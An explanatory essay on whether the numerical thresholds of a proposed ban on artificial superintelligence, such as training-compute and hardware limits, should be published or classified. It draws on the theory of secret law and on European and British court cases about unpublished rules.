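# Should the Thresholds of an AI Prohibition Be Published or Classified?

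## What would be published or kept secret?

Artificial superintelligence means AI that would outperform people at practically every mental task. Some researchers, legislators and campaigners want governments to ban building it, by statute or treaty, because they fear that people would lose control of it. To enforce such a ban, officials need an operative threshold, which is the number, test score or list entry that determines whether the ban covers a particular model or data centre.

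Legislatures normally publish the whole of a law, including its thresholds. Publishing a precise AI threshold carries two risks. It might show a hostile state or a criminal group where dangerous capability lies (the disclosure risk), and a company that knows the limit can design a system to fall just below it while keeping most of what the limit was meant to stop (threshold engineering). The argument against secrecy is fair notice, the requirement that people can find out what a rule forbids before anyone punishes them under it. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) already directs US agencies to set a threshold for "covered frontier models" through a classified process.

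### From a general ban to a number

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as a system whose abilities match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also counts if someone could easily modify it to reach the human level. People who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison.

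An engineer facing that penalty cannot tell from the definition whether next month's model is legal, because it doesn't specify how many domains make a broad range or which humans the model has to match. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the first test differently, as beating human performance in most domains or tasks. Some models already on sale might meet one wording but not the other.

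The bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which Stan reports as any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. That is the bill's one number, and most of the remaining detail would come later from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive humans. Somebody would have to decide how much deception counts. The bill has little chance in the present Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, but any ban written in general terms would leave the same kind of decision to experts.

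*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, is much more detailed. It sets out fifteen articles of a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Article I forbids superintelligence "by any means". Article II defines it as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test for that, so Article II also has the parties presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits in Article IV without permission was aiming for superintelligence. In an ordinary case, the parties would then only have to show that someone had exceeded the limits without permission, and would not need to argue about the definition.

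A Coalition Technical Body maintains those limits. Its head can change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of only the United States and China, approves it. Article III does not require anyone to publish the new limits. Other details, such as exactly which chips count as AI chips, go into technical annexes that nobody has written yet. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and think a real treaty might leave them out of the main text, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to separate agreements with each country.

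An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would have a conference of all member states adopt and revise the annexes. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. The later draft has no such conference. This matters because two governments can keep a classified annex (a part of a law or treaty that only authorised people may read) secret far more easily than a hundred can.

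### Four kinds of threshold

**Training compute.** Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The MIRI draft sets three limits.

| Activity | Limit | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, monitoring, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
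| Post-training (further training of an existing model) | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Any training run | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The limit on post-training is lower because 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP already existed by mid-2025. Many were free to download, so a treaty could not recall them, but it could stop people from modifying them heavily.

Compute is a measurable proxy for a danger that nobody can measure directly. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they point out that no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ban at 10^24 because they expected models below that limit to be harmless with the algorithms of 2025, and because they wanted a safety margin between the limit and the point where danger begins.

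Even if the limit doesn't change, the margin shrinks over time, and it shrinks equally fast whether the limit is published or secret. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, one year later, a training run at the limit would achieve what used to take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the front of the field in August 2025.

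Experts also disagree publicly about where the threshold belongs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, compares eight proposals. Four would forbid training above a specific compute level, and those levels run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. Governments have used figures in the same range for less restrictive rules. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites 10^25 in the EU's AI Act, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and 10^26 in an earlier US order that required developers to report. A government that classified its threshold would therefore conceal only where it falls within a published range.

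**Scores on capability tests.** A threshold can also concern what a finished model is able to do. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has set itself several of these. One is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades company policies, found that only one of Anthropic's thresholds, on the acceleration of AI research, included a number, and that the company did not explain how it would measure it. Thresholds this imprecise may be enough for a company policing itself, but a criminal court would need a fixed set of test items and a pass mark.

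Another drawback of tests is that they come after training, when the dangerous system may already exist. In the MIRI draft, tests supplement the compute limits. The technical body may test models trained within the limits, and it uses the results to judge whether the limits need to change.

The draft lists both allowed and restricted techniques. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only methods on an AI Technique Whitelist. Article VIII restricts other research, including work on more efficient AI chips, AI methods beyond machine learning, and ways of training that would work outside monitored facilities. A Research Controls division classifies restricted research as "controlled", which may continue under monitoring, or "banned", and answers questions from researchers, organisations and governments about where the boundaries are.

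The division's answers could matter more than the list. In the earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, restricted research includes any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes them more capable or efficient. The MIRI draft is narrower and covers methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation required. This is better for a researcher with a modest improvement, who nevertheless has to ask what "significantly" means. Article VIII does not require the division to publish its reply. Private replies would amount to secret law, which includes authoritative interpretations that officials withhold from the public as well as hidden rules.

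Lists could grow longer if a ban came late. *The Closing Window* (2026), which uses the MIRI draft as its template, considers the case where catastrophically dangerous systems already exist. Governments would then also have to monitor models as they run, either by detecting forbidden uses or by checking that chips run only approved models.

**Amounts of hardware.** Under the MIRI draft, any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents has to sit in a declared and monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at standard precision. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025.

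The hardware limit backs up the compute limits. If the sixteen chips use a lower precision that doubles their speed, and half their capacity goes to useful work, they perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could pass the reporting limit of 10^22 FLOP unnoticed in just over a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

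### What can be hidden, and from whom

A "secret threshold" may mean that a government hides the existence of the rule, the metric it uses, the number, the items in a test, the reasoning behind the choice, or the results for particular models. The government can also withhold any of these from some groups while sharing it with others. The table gives the main effect of withholding each item from each group.

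| Item kept secret | From the public | From regulated firms | From other states | From legislators and courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of the rule | Nobody outside can object to it or report a breach | Firms comply only by luck | Rivals see no restraint to match | No oversight |
| Metric | People know of a ban but not what it counts | Firms do not know what to measure | States cannot compare their limits | Nobody can check that the metric fits the statute |
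| Number | Outsiders cannot judge how strict the ban is | Firms cannot aim just below it, or be sure of staying below it | Rivals cannot read off where officials think danger begins | Judges cannot tell whether a firm broke the rule |
| Test items | Independent scientists cannot check the test | Firms cannot train a model to pass | Rivals cannot use the items as a guide to hazards | Review rests on the testers' word |
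| Reasoning | Critics cannot contest the number | Firms can comply but cannot argue for a change | Rivals do not learn which ability worries officials | Nobody can detect an arbitrary choice |
| Results | People cannot see how close current models come | A firm cannot tell why its model failed | Rivals do not learn how far the leaders have got | Nobody can check that officials treat firms alike |

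A government can also keep the number secret while disclosing that it exists, what it covers and who supervises it. This approach, called signposting, settles some rows of the table but leaves the top one open.

The MIRI draft makes its metric, its numbers and the reasons for them public, but it restricts test results. Article XIII allows the technical body to give member states a summary of the results. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes the details as "secret by default", to be released only if the head of the body thinks it necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The United States and China would probably see more than a summary, because Article X forbids the technical body to withhold from them any information relevant to compliance. Disputes between member states go to the Executive Council, so national courts would depend on what their own governments chose to show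 them.

In a treaty, "other states" has to mean states outside it, or at least outside its core group of members, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every run above 10^22 FLOP and cannot do that without knowing the limits.

### Two worries, two audiences

If the coalition moved the 10^24 FLOP threshold into a classified annex and let cleared staff at six AI companies read it, a government outside the treaty could not use the number as a hint about where danger begins unless someone leaked the annex. But because their staff would know the number, any of the six companies could still plan its next run at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP and use every technique its engineers know to get more out of that compute.

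Disclosure risk concerns outsiders, so keeping a threshold secret from them is enough to deal with it. Regulated firms are the ones who do threshold engineering, so secrecy can prevent it only if the threshold is hidden from them too. The people who could go to prison for crossing the line would then be unable to find out where it was. The threat from hostile states or terrorists therefore doesn't justify hiding a threshold from the companies subject to it. Doing that needs a separate and stronger argument, because it weakens fair notice much more. Secrecy is easier to justify for test items, because a firm can know the subject of a test and the pass mark without seeing the questions.

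Telling only the firms also requires that there be few of them. That is plausible for training runs near 10^24 FLOP. But the 16-chip limit applies to anyone with half a million dollars to spend, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university lab. No government could give security clearances to everyone who might exceed that limit.

Scher and colleagues address threshold engineering without keeping the numbers secret. Article VIII restricts training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds", and Article V forbids owners from splitting up their chips or rotating them among sites to escape monitoring. Both rules work even when people know the limits, though an inspector might struggle to prove what a training method was optimised for.

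## Why should law be public?

A government could give fair notice of an AI threshold without publishing it, by writing privately to every company it binds. The case for letting anyone else see the number depends on what publication does besides giving that warning. Most writing on the question starts from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that unpublished rules fail as law.

### Fuller's argument and his exception

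In 1958 Fuller and the British philosopher H.L.A. Hart debated in the *Harvard Law Review* whether Nazi statutes had been law. Hart thought they had, however evil they were. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that a legal system exists to a greater or lesser degree. The Nazis had passed retroactive statutes, their courts ignored the written law when it suited them, and there were repeated rumours of secret laws, including one that supposedly legalised the killings in concentration camps. Fuller asked whether anyone would seriously want postwar German courts to search Hitler's files for unpublished laws and decide people's rights by them.

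Democracies have a milder version of the problem of secret law. Fuller wrote that agencies issue unpublished instructions in good faith because they regard them as internal matters, but that the instructions can seriously affect citizens' rights. Secret instructions can also wreck a published statute by giving it an outrageous interpretation. Officials could do this to the Sanders bill by deciding in a classified memo that no system yet built has a broad enough range of abilities to fall under the ban. The ban would remain law, but nobody outside the government would know that it covered no existing system.

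Fuller's 1964 book *The Morality of Law* sets out eight principles for judging a legal system, one of which is that governments publish their laws. Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, a survey for the Brennan Center for Justice, quotes Fuller's argument that publishing laws is worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred reads them. Those readers can criticise bad laws and catch officials who ignore the law.

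Fuller allowed an exception, which Benjamin (2017) quotes in *The Many Faces of Secrecy*. A legislature that pays for research into a new weapon may have to hide the details, which he called a "grim necessity". But he could think of no emergency that would justify hiding a law that creates a new crime or changes the requirements for a valid will.

An AI threshold resembles both the weapons budget and the new crime in Fuller's examples, because it may help an enemy and also marks the edge of a serious offence. The examples differ in who has to follow the rule. A weapons budget directs officials, while ordinary people have to obey criminal law and make their own wills. By that test, the threshold belongs with criminal law. A defender of secrecy could answer that the public would still know about the crime and lack only one detail, but that detail would be the only precise part of the crime's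 definition.

### Three grounds for publishing laws

The simplest reason is that people can comply with a rule only if they can find out what it is. Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer, complained that judges made law the way a man trains a dog, by waiting for it to do something wrong and then beating it. Philosophers from Thomas Aquinas to Hart have described law as a set of rules that create obligations. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in a passage reproduced in the blog post *On Secret Law* (2016) that any such description requires the government to share a law with the officials who administer it and with the people subject to it.

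A second reason is accountability. Citizens can judge a public rule and get it changed. Goitein's main example is the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves surveillance requests in secret. In 2006 the court interpreted the Patriot Act to let the National Security Agency collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the act twice before Edward Snowden leaked the interpretation in 2013. Once the public could object, Congress let the act lapse for two days in June 2015 and then passed a law to end the programme. Secrecy had also let the court avoid explaining itself. It wrote no opinion defending the programme until after the leak, and critics found that opinion weak.

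Bentham, in *Of Promulgation of the Laws*, thought publishing the reasons for laws was almost as important as publishing the laws themselves. *Secret Reason-Giving* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2020) says that public reasons can improve decisions and deter abuses of authority. The reasons for an AI threshold may be more sensitive than the number. A terrorist would learn very little from "No training above 10^24 FLOP", but would learn what to try from an explanation that models above that size can help design a particular kind of pathogen.

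Publication also limits arbitrary power. If only officials know a rule, they can relax it for a friend or tighten it for a critic. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that the emperor Caligula posted his laws in tiny letters on high pillars to trap people. *Secret Law* (Manes, 2018) gives a modern example, the No-Fly List, which stops people from flying in US airspace. The government kept secret the basic rules for adding and removing names, so a traveller on the list could hardly argue that officials had misapplied them.

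Christopher Kutz, a Berkeley law professor whom Goitein quotes, gives another reason, which applies even to people a rule will never affect. Laws express what a society stands for, and people who cannot see their state's laws cannot tell whether they agree with it. Most Americans will never interrogate anyone or be interrogated, but Kutz thinks they all have a stake in whether their government permits torture. His argument clearly applies to a ban on superintelligence. It applies less to the numerical threshold, which reveals little about a society's values unless officials have set it so high that it contradicts the ban.

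Kutz also counts some law as secret merely because it is obscure. Nelson (2019), in *Secret Law Revisited*, argues instead that obscurity is a problem only when it defeats citizens' interest in being informed. Nelson's view fits AI thresholds better. Few voters know what 10^24 FLOP means, but if the figure is public, a journalist can ask a computer scientist and print the answer.

### Knowing the rule and being punished under it

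Fuller listed failure to publish among the ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. Donohue, a law professor at Georgetown, goes further in *(Dys)Functional Secrecy* (2019), arguing that a system that hides its law from the public is not a legal system, even on the view of legal positivists such as Hart, who think a rule can be law whether or not it is a good one. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh disagrees in *Logically Private Laws* (2018). He argues that elected representatives can pass a law by the proper procedure and keep it secret, and that a secret treaty can give two countries peace without either population knowing it exists.

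This dispute has little bearing on AI thresholds, because nobody proposes to hide the whole ban. Under a public statute with a classified annex, a company would know that a law existed, but it would still want to know whether a court could fairly punish the company.

Brian Kogelmann's *Publicity and the Rule of Law* (2021) argues that publicity is a condition on punishment, so the state may hold people accountable for breaking a law only if they were aware that it regulated their conduct. Kogelmann rejects the view of some theorists that people must know the laws they live under, and the view of others that people must be able to look them up.

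In one respect this makes private notice better than publication. A company that has signed for a classified letter knows about the limit, whereas someone who owns 17 AI chips may never have looked at an official gazette. It is less clear whether Kogelmann's condition is met when a company knows that a secret limit exists but not what it is. The company is aware that a law regulates its training runs. If that awareness is enough, the condition would let a court punish people who could not have worked out how to comply, so guidance has to remain a separate requirement.

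Dan-Cohen (1984), in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, offers a different way to separate what people must know from what they need not. Conduct rules guide the public, and decision rules guide officials. "Do not steal" is a conduct rule, and "Punish convicted thieves" is a decision rule for judges. Dan-Cohen imagines the public and officials in separate soundproof rooms, where each group hears only its own rules, and calls this acoustic separation. In the real world, each group learns the other's rules, so a lenient decision rule can weaken a conduct rule. If drivers learn that the police ignore anyone less than 10% over the speed limit, many will treat that higher speed as the limit.

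Dan-Cohen thinks real legal systems partly imitate the soundproof rooms by making some rules easier for officials to learn than for the public. He concludes that this practice is compatible with the rule of law, but that compatibility alone does not make it legitimate.

An AI threshold is a conduct rule because engineers have to plan their training runs around it, so Dan-Cohen's distinction gives no reason to hide it from them. The distinction does give some support for hiding rules that only inspectors follow, such as which patterns of electricity use should prompt a visit, or how far over the limit a run must go before they recommend prosecution. Companies are safe under a hidden enforcement rule only if it is at least as lenient as the published limit. If the published limit were 10^24 FLOP and prosecutors secretly enforced 5 × 10^23, they would be punishing companies that had obeyed the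 law.

### A ban that binds six companies

In the earlier example, six AI companies have cleared staff who can read a classified limit of 10^24 FLOP. Those companies have the guidance they need if the people who plan and approve training runs are cleared. A seventh company knows only that some limit exists, so it has to ask before it trains anything large, and it may not know what counts as large. The government could solve this by publishing a much lower figure above which everyone must ask. Private notice can therefore provide enough guidance when a ban binds few companies and newcomers can tell that they need to ask.

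Some defenders of secrecy think this is enough, because people have no claim to see rules they do not have to follow. Goitein answers that a rule can affect people it does not bind. Surveillance rules impose no duties on ordinary citizens but determine how much privacy they have. Similarly, everyone would live with the consequences of a compute limit that was too high, even though hardly anyone could afford to break a limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the government classified the limit, voters could not tell whether it was at the strict or the lenient end of the range that experts have proposed.

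If the thresholds were classified but disclosed privately to AI companies, those companies could lobby to change them. Goitein notes that Congress made US agencies invite public comment on new regulations because it believed that outside experts and affected people would improve them. If only six AI companies can comment on a threshold, officials will hear detailed arguments for raising it and very few for lowering it. Private notice makes this imbalance worse than complete secrecy would, because it informs only one side.

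Showing the threshold to a few legislators helps only a little. Jack Goldsmith, who once led the Justice Department office that writes binding legal opinions for the executive branch, observed that members of the intelligence committees have little to gain from secret fights with the executive. They cannot tell voters when they win, and if an attack follows, the public will hear that they had restricted the government. A legislator who pressed for a stricter AI limit in a closed session would get no credit for it either.

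The third ground, protection from arbitrary power, does not strictly require publication to everyone. Each of the six companies knows its own limit and can object if officials change it without a reason. But a company cannot see whether a rival received a more generous letter. An independent court or inspector could compare the letters if it had access to all of them and the power to act.

Secret courts have a discouraging record, though. The surveillance court nearly always heard only from the government, and Goitein knew of only one company that had challenged one of its orders before the Snowden leak. An AI company would have a much stronger incentive to sue, because a strict limit could ruin its business. But no company would challenge its limit for being too generous, and the people endangered by a generous limit would not know they had reason to complain.

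### The case for limited secrecy

MacIntosh defends laws that can work only while they are secret. Some would fail if published because people would evade them, which is the worry about threshold engineering. Others would fail because the people they benefit might misguidedly repeal them. He says that Canada's party leaders have long had a little-known pact to block any bill restoring the death penalty, because they think public anger after a terrible crime would not reflect what Canadians really want. He also points out that suspicion alone can change behaviour. For example, people who are unsure where hate speech law draws the line tend to stay well away from it.

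His second reason is an argument against accountability. It requires officials to know better than the public what the public wants. His safeguards are oversight by elected representatives and the good character of officials. A government could use the same reasoning to hide an unreasonable AI ban because it believed the public would be wrong to reject it.

The first reason is more persuasive, but it fits an AI ban badly. MacIntosh writes that secret laws work by "stealth and ambush", as when the police listen to a suspect who thinks the call is private. An ambush catches people after they have broken the law. A ban on superintelligence is meant to stop anyone from breaking it, so a prosecutor who surprises a company after the training run has finished may be too late.

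Defenders of a classified AI threshold can make a better argument without MacIntosh's bolder claims. The legislature would publish the ban, the penalties, the metric and the name of the supervising body. Judges, selected legislators and every company near the limit would receive the number itself. Only outsiders would lack it, and few of them could use it for anything lawful. The government could publish the number later if secrecy proved unnecessary, but could not take it back once published. Publishing it by mistake could help someone build a system that kills very large numbers of people, so it makes sense to start with secrecy, which officials can reverse.

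Some secrecy about how officials choose the threshold is even easier to defend. Donohue thinks that private deliberation helps people speak frankly and change their minds. The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 kept their debates secret but published the text, and James Madison later said that public debates would never have produced a constitution. Donohue's defence covers scientists' private debates about where to set an AI threshold, but it doesn't cover keeping the threshold secret once officials adopt it.

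The disagreement is largely about whether the threshold is part of the law or a fact that officials use in applying it. Manes notes that most people accept that a judge can seal a search warrant, but would not accept secret law on when the police may search. Rudesill argues that the US constitutional norm against secret law is stronger than the norm against secret facts. Defenders of a classified threshold would say that the ban is the law and the threshold is a sensitive fact, like the address on the warrant. Under Goitein's definition, the threshold is law because it is binding and sets a standard for future conduct. Her definition fits better because the threshold governs every training run that any company plans, whereas an address concerns one search.

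But the threshold is also a sensitive fact, which complicates Goitein's argument that agencies should rarely need to withhold regulations because general rules do not name targets, dates or sources. When a legal opinion mixes law with operational details, officials can black out the details and release the rest. They cannot do that with "no training above 10^24 FLOP", because blacking out the number would remove the rule.

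Goitein accepts that a rule could in theory be too revealing to publish, but she worries that if officials may hide rules in the rare cases that justify it, they will hide many others too. She also thinks that past warnings about disclosure were exaggerated. After newspapers exposed President George W. Bush's secret wiretapping programme, the government asked Congress to continue it under a public law, and officials went on praising its results. This is good evidence about surveillance but weaker evidence about AI, where the fear is that outsiders will copy a dangerous system rather than avoid a wiretap.

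### Limits on secrecy

Goitein found a lot of secret law in the US government. Between 2004 and 2014 the United States made 807 secret agreements with other countries, 42% of its international agreements in that period. She proposes six reforms:

- A group of senior officials from several agencies, and not the agency that wrote a rule, would decide whether to withhold it.
- They could withhold it only if publication were highly likely to lead to death, serious injury or significant economic or property damage.
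- Some things could never be secret, including pure legal analysis and interpretations that stretch a statute beyond its ordinary meaning.
- The executive would immediately show every secret rule to Congress, the courts and independent oversight bodies.
- Secrecy would expire after four years, with at most two renewals, so that no rule stayed secret for more than twelve.
- Each body would publish an index of its secret rules by date and subject.

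The third reform would forbid officials from deciding in a classified memo that no system has a "broad enough" range. The second would require them to show that the number itself is dangerous, which they might well be unable to do if it falls inside a range that experts already debate in public.

The four-year limit on secrecy suits AI less well. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, by the time voters learned that their government had set the compute threshold too high, a training run at that threshold could achieve what had once taken 81 times the compute. The old threshold would still be useful to a hostile state, which could divide it by 81 to estimate the current one. A shorter period would serve accountability better and sacrifice little extra secrecy.

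Rudesill's *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* studies the closest existing model for a secret AI threshold, the classified documents that accompany some US statutes. According to Goitein, Congress began attaching a classified schedule of spending amounts and staff limits to its intelligence budget in 1979, to control the agencies more closely than a public lump sum would allow. The schedule held only numbers at first, but later annexes also contained substantive rules. Rudesill found that references to such documents in public statutes had risen sharply in recent years. He compares living with secret law, abolishing it and reforming it, and proposes principles for governing it. The history suggests that a statute allowing a classified AI annex should specify exactly what the annex may contain, for example only a single compute figure.

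Manes judges a secret rule by five characteristics, rather than supporting a blanket ban on secret law or complete deference to the government. The table applies these characteristics to an AI threshold.

| Characteristic | Easier to justify | Harder to justify |
|---|---|---|
| Effects outside government | The rule tells inspectors which sites to visit first | The rule decides who goes to prison |
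| Novelty | The number lies within a range that experts have discussed | Officials adopt a metric that nobody expected |
| Detail disclosed | The public knows the metric and a rough range | The public knows only that a limit exists |
| Duration | Officials release each number after a fixed period | Officials never release it |
| Depth of secrecy | Legislators and judges can read the number | A few officials keep it to themselves |

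A secret threshold for a criminal ban does badly on the first row whatever officials do, because the threshold determines who has committed a crime. Officials have more control over how it does on the other four rows.

Manes also wants courts to adopt a clear-statement rule, under which they would not read a statute as permitting secret law unless the legislature had plainly said so. Suppose a ban required an agency to set compute limits but did not mention secrecy. Under this rule, the agency would have to publish the limits or ask the legislature for permission to classify them. If the legislature agreed to classify them, voters could still see which representatives had voted to keep the limits secret.

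## What have courts done with unpublished rules?

Courts in Europe and the United States have often had to decide whether a government may enforce a rule it never published. None of the leading cases concerned AI, but one, about the objects passengers may take into an aircraft cabin, involved rules much like a public ban with a classified annex.

### The tennis rackets

On 25 September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis rackets in his cabin bag. He boarded with them anyway, and staff ordered him off the plane. Heinrich asked an Austrian tribunal to declare their actions illegal. The tribunal asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether a regulation can bind people if part of it has never appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

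The Court of Justice of the European Communities described two regulations in *A list of articles prohibited on board aeroplanes cannot be enforced* (2009). The first, from 2002, was public and banned "baseball clubs or similar instruments", among other items. The second, from 2003, put more detailed measures in an annex that the European Commission never published. Passengers could read the general ban but had to guess whether a tennis racket was similar enough to a baseball bat. Yet the Commission itself wrote, in the preamble to a later amendment, that passengers needed clear information about banned items.

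The 2002 regulation did allow some secrecy. According to Sharpston (2008), in *Gottfried Heinrich*, the Commission could withhold performance criteria and tests for equipment, detailed procedures containing sensitive information, and detailed criteria for exempting people from security measures. National authorities received this material and passed it on to those who needed to know.

The court's summary, *Advocate General Sharpston suggests that the implementing regulation on aviation security* (2008), describes the opinion of Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston, an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges decide. She argued that an annex is part of the law it belongs to. Otherwise, legislators could avoid publishing anything by moving the substance into an annex, which she thought the Commission had done. The Commission had said that secrecy would help prevent unlawful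 acts, but Sharpston replied that even a more thorough explanation would not have excused it from publishing.

She also found a "fundamental absurdity" in the Commission's position. In January 2004 it had issued a press release describing some of the banned items. If the list was secret, the Commission broke the law by describing it, and if it was not, the Commission should have published it properly. Because the Commission had withheld the annex deliberately and repeatedly, Sharpston wanted the court to declare the whole regulation non-existent. In EU law, people must obey an invalid act until a court strikes it down, but a non-existent act never had any legal force.

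The judges chose a narrower solution in March 2009. They held that the annex had no binding force "in so far as it seeks to impose obligations on individuals", and left the rest of the regulation alone. Because the annex was unpublished, they would not say for certain that it had changed the list of banned items, though they thought the evidence suggested it had. If so, the regulation would be invalid for a further reason, since a list of banned items was not in any category the Commission could keep secret.

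Sharpston's point about annexes also applies to a statute that banned "dangerous AI" and put the threshold of 10^24 FLOP in a classified annex, because most of the statute's substance would be in the annex. She also saw little logic in publishing general guidelines on banned items while hiding a fuller version, but that argument applies less well to AI. A hijacker learns almost nothing from reading that tennis rackets are banned, but a hostile government might learn something from a compute limit that it could not learn from the words "dangerous AI".

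### A public regulation and a secret decision

The Commission published the full rules for passengers in August 2008, four months after Sharpston's opinion and before the judgment. The EU then divided its aviation security law into public and classified measures. The Commission would generally publish any measure that directly affected passengers. It explained in the preamble to a 2010 regulation that it would treat sensitive measures as classified and adopt them separately, in a decision addressed to the member states.

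This division depends on a difference between two kinds of EU law, regulations and decisions. Under the treaty article that Sharpston quoted, the EU had to publish every regulation, but a decision took effect once the EU notified the parties it was addressed to. A passenger can therefore look up whether an object is banned without learning how little explosive a scanner can detect. Similarly, American nuclear regulators publish an outline of the standard for defending power plants against attack and keep the details confidential.

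Timmermans (2009), writing for the court in *Gottfried Heinrich*, ruled that the EU had to publish the list of banned items. The same applied to any measure that imposed obligations on individuals, whether directly or by telling member states to impose them. By the same reasoning, the EU could not put the compute limit for data centres in the secret decision, even if that decision formally bound only the member states, which would then prosecute companies that exceeded the limit. The EU could still keep secret its instructions on how inspectors should look for undeclared data centres.

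### When companies know the test and the public does not

The court has since dealt with rules that were available to companies but not to the public. An EU directive sets maximum levels of tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide for cigarettes. The limits are public, but the directive requires laboratories to measure these levels using International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO) methods that never appeared in the Official Journal. In 2018 a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking asked the authorities to withdraw cigarettes that it believed exceeded the limits. It argued that the ISO method does not take enough account of how smokers partly cover the filter when they hold a cigarette.

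In its first ruling, which it summarised in *Filter cigarettes* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the ISO methods bound manufacturers, who could get the official text from national standards bodies, but not the public generally. A Dutch court then decided that the method was inconsistent with the directive, and an appeal brought the case back to the Court of Justice.

The second ruling helped the manufacturers but made secrecy harder to defend. In *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the foundation could not insist on a different method because it, too, had seen the official text. But the court also held that the foundation must be able to check whether cigarettes comply, so access to the methods has to be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and the EU has to pay for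 it. *Is it really all about the money*, an article on European standards, describes a similar ruling from March 2024 that certain product standards form part of EU law and should be free to read.

The 2022 ruling is the best European support for showing a threshold only to the firms it binds, since it held that private access was enough to bind a company. The 2026 ruling weighs against limiting access to those firms. The foundation neither made cigarettes nor had duties under the limits, but the judges let it check them because it worked for public health, which the directive was meant to protect. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could make the same claim about a compute limit. However, the cigarette methods were unpublished for commercial reasons, and nobody argued that a reader could use them to cause a disaster. The court has not decided how much access outsiders should have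 when publication might be dangerous.

### Britain's unpublished detention policy

British courts have considered instructions that bound only officials but determined what happened to other people. In April 2006 the Home Office faced a scandal for releasing about a thousand foreign prisoners without considering whether to deport them. Its published policy presumed that foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences should go free while officials considered deportation. But from April 2006 until September 2008, caseworkers secretly followed a different policy and detained nearly all of them. A prisoner who argued for release under the published policy was therefore relying on a test that officials no longer used.

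In 2011 a majority of the UK Supreme Court held that the government had falsely imprisoned the detainees who sued, including Walumba Lumba. Lord Dyson, who gave the leading judgment, said that the government must publish what people need to know about a policy to argue their case before officials decide it. He said it need not publish every detail, and he accepted that compelling reasons, such as national security, might justify withholding some policies.

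Lumba won only nominal damages, because the Home Office could lawfully have detained him under the published policy. The same could happen to an AI company. Suppose the inspectors who approve large training runs under the MIRI draft secretly decided to refuse every application above 10^23 FLOP. Companies would spend months preparing applications that could not succeed, and a court that followed Lumba would probably find the policy unlawful. But a company would get little compensation if the inspectors could show they would have refused its application under the published rules too.

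### Signposting and surveillance

Signposting secret rules became legally important in Britain after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other groups complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases against the intelligence services and can examine secret evidence in closed sessions. One complaint was that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, followed rules the public could not see when it received communications that American agencies had intercepted.

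The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", and people must be able to find that law and broadly foresee how it will apply to them. The government said that some of its internal arrangements had to stay secret, or "below the waterline". In December 2014 the tribunal agreed that they could remain secret if the public had an adequate indication of them and independent bodies supervised them.

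During the case, the government disclosed a few paragraphs summarizing its arrangements for American material but kept most of the detail secret. The tribunal ruled in February 2015 that the system had been unlawful before this disclosure, and that the disclosure had made it lawful.

The closed process did uncover some breaches. In June 2015 the tribunal found that GCHQ had broken its internal rules in handling two complainants' communications. It had kept Amnesty's communications for too long, and it had not followed its procedure when selecting communications of the Legal Resources Centre, a South African group, for examination. Neither group could have discovered its breach alone, because neither had seen the rules.

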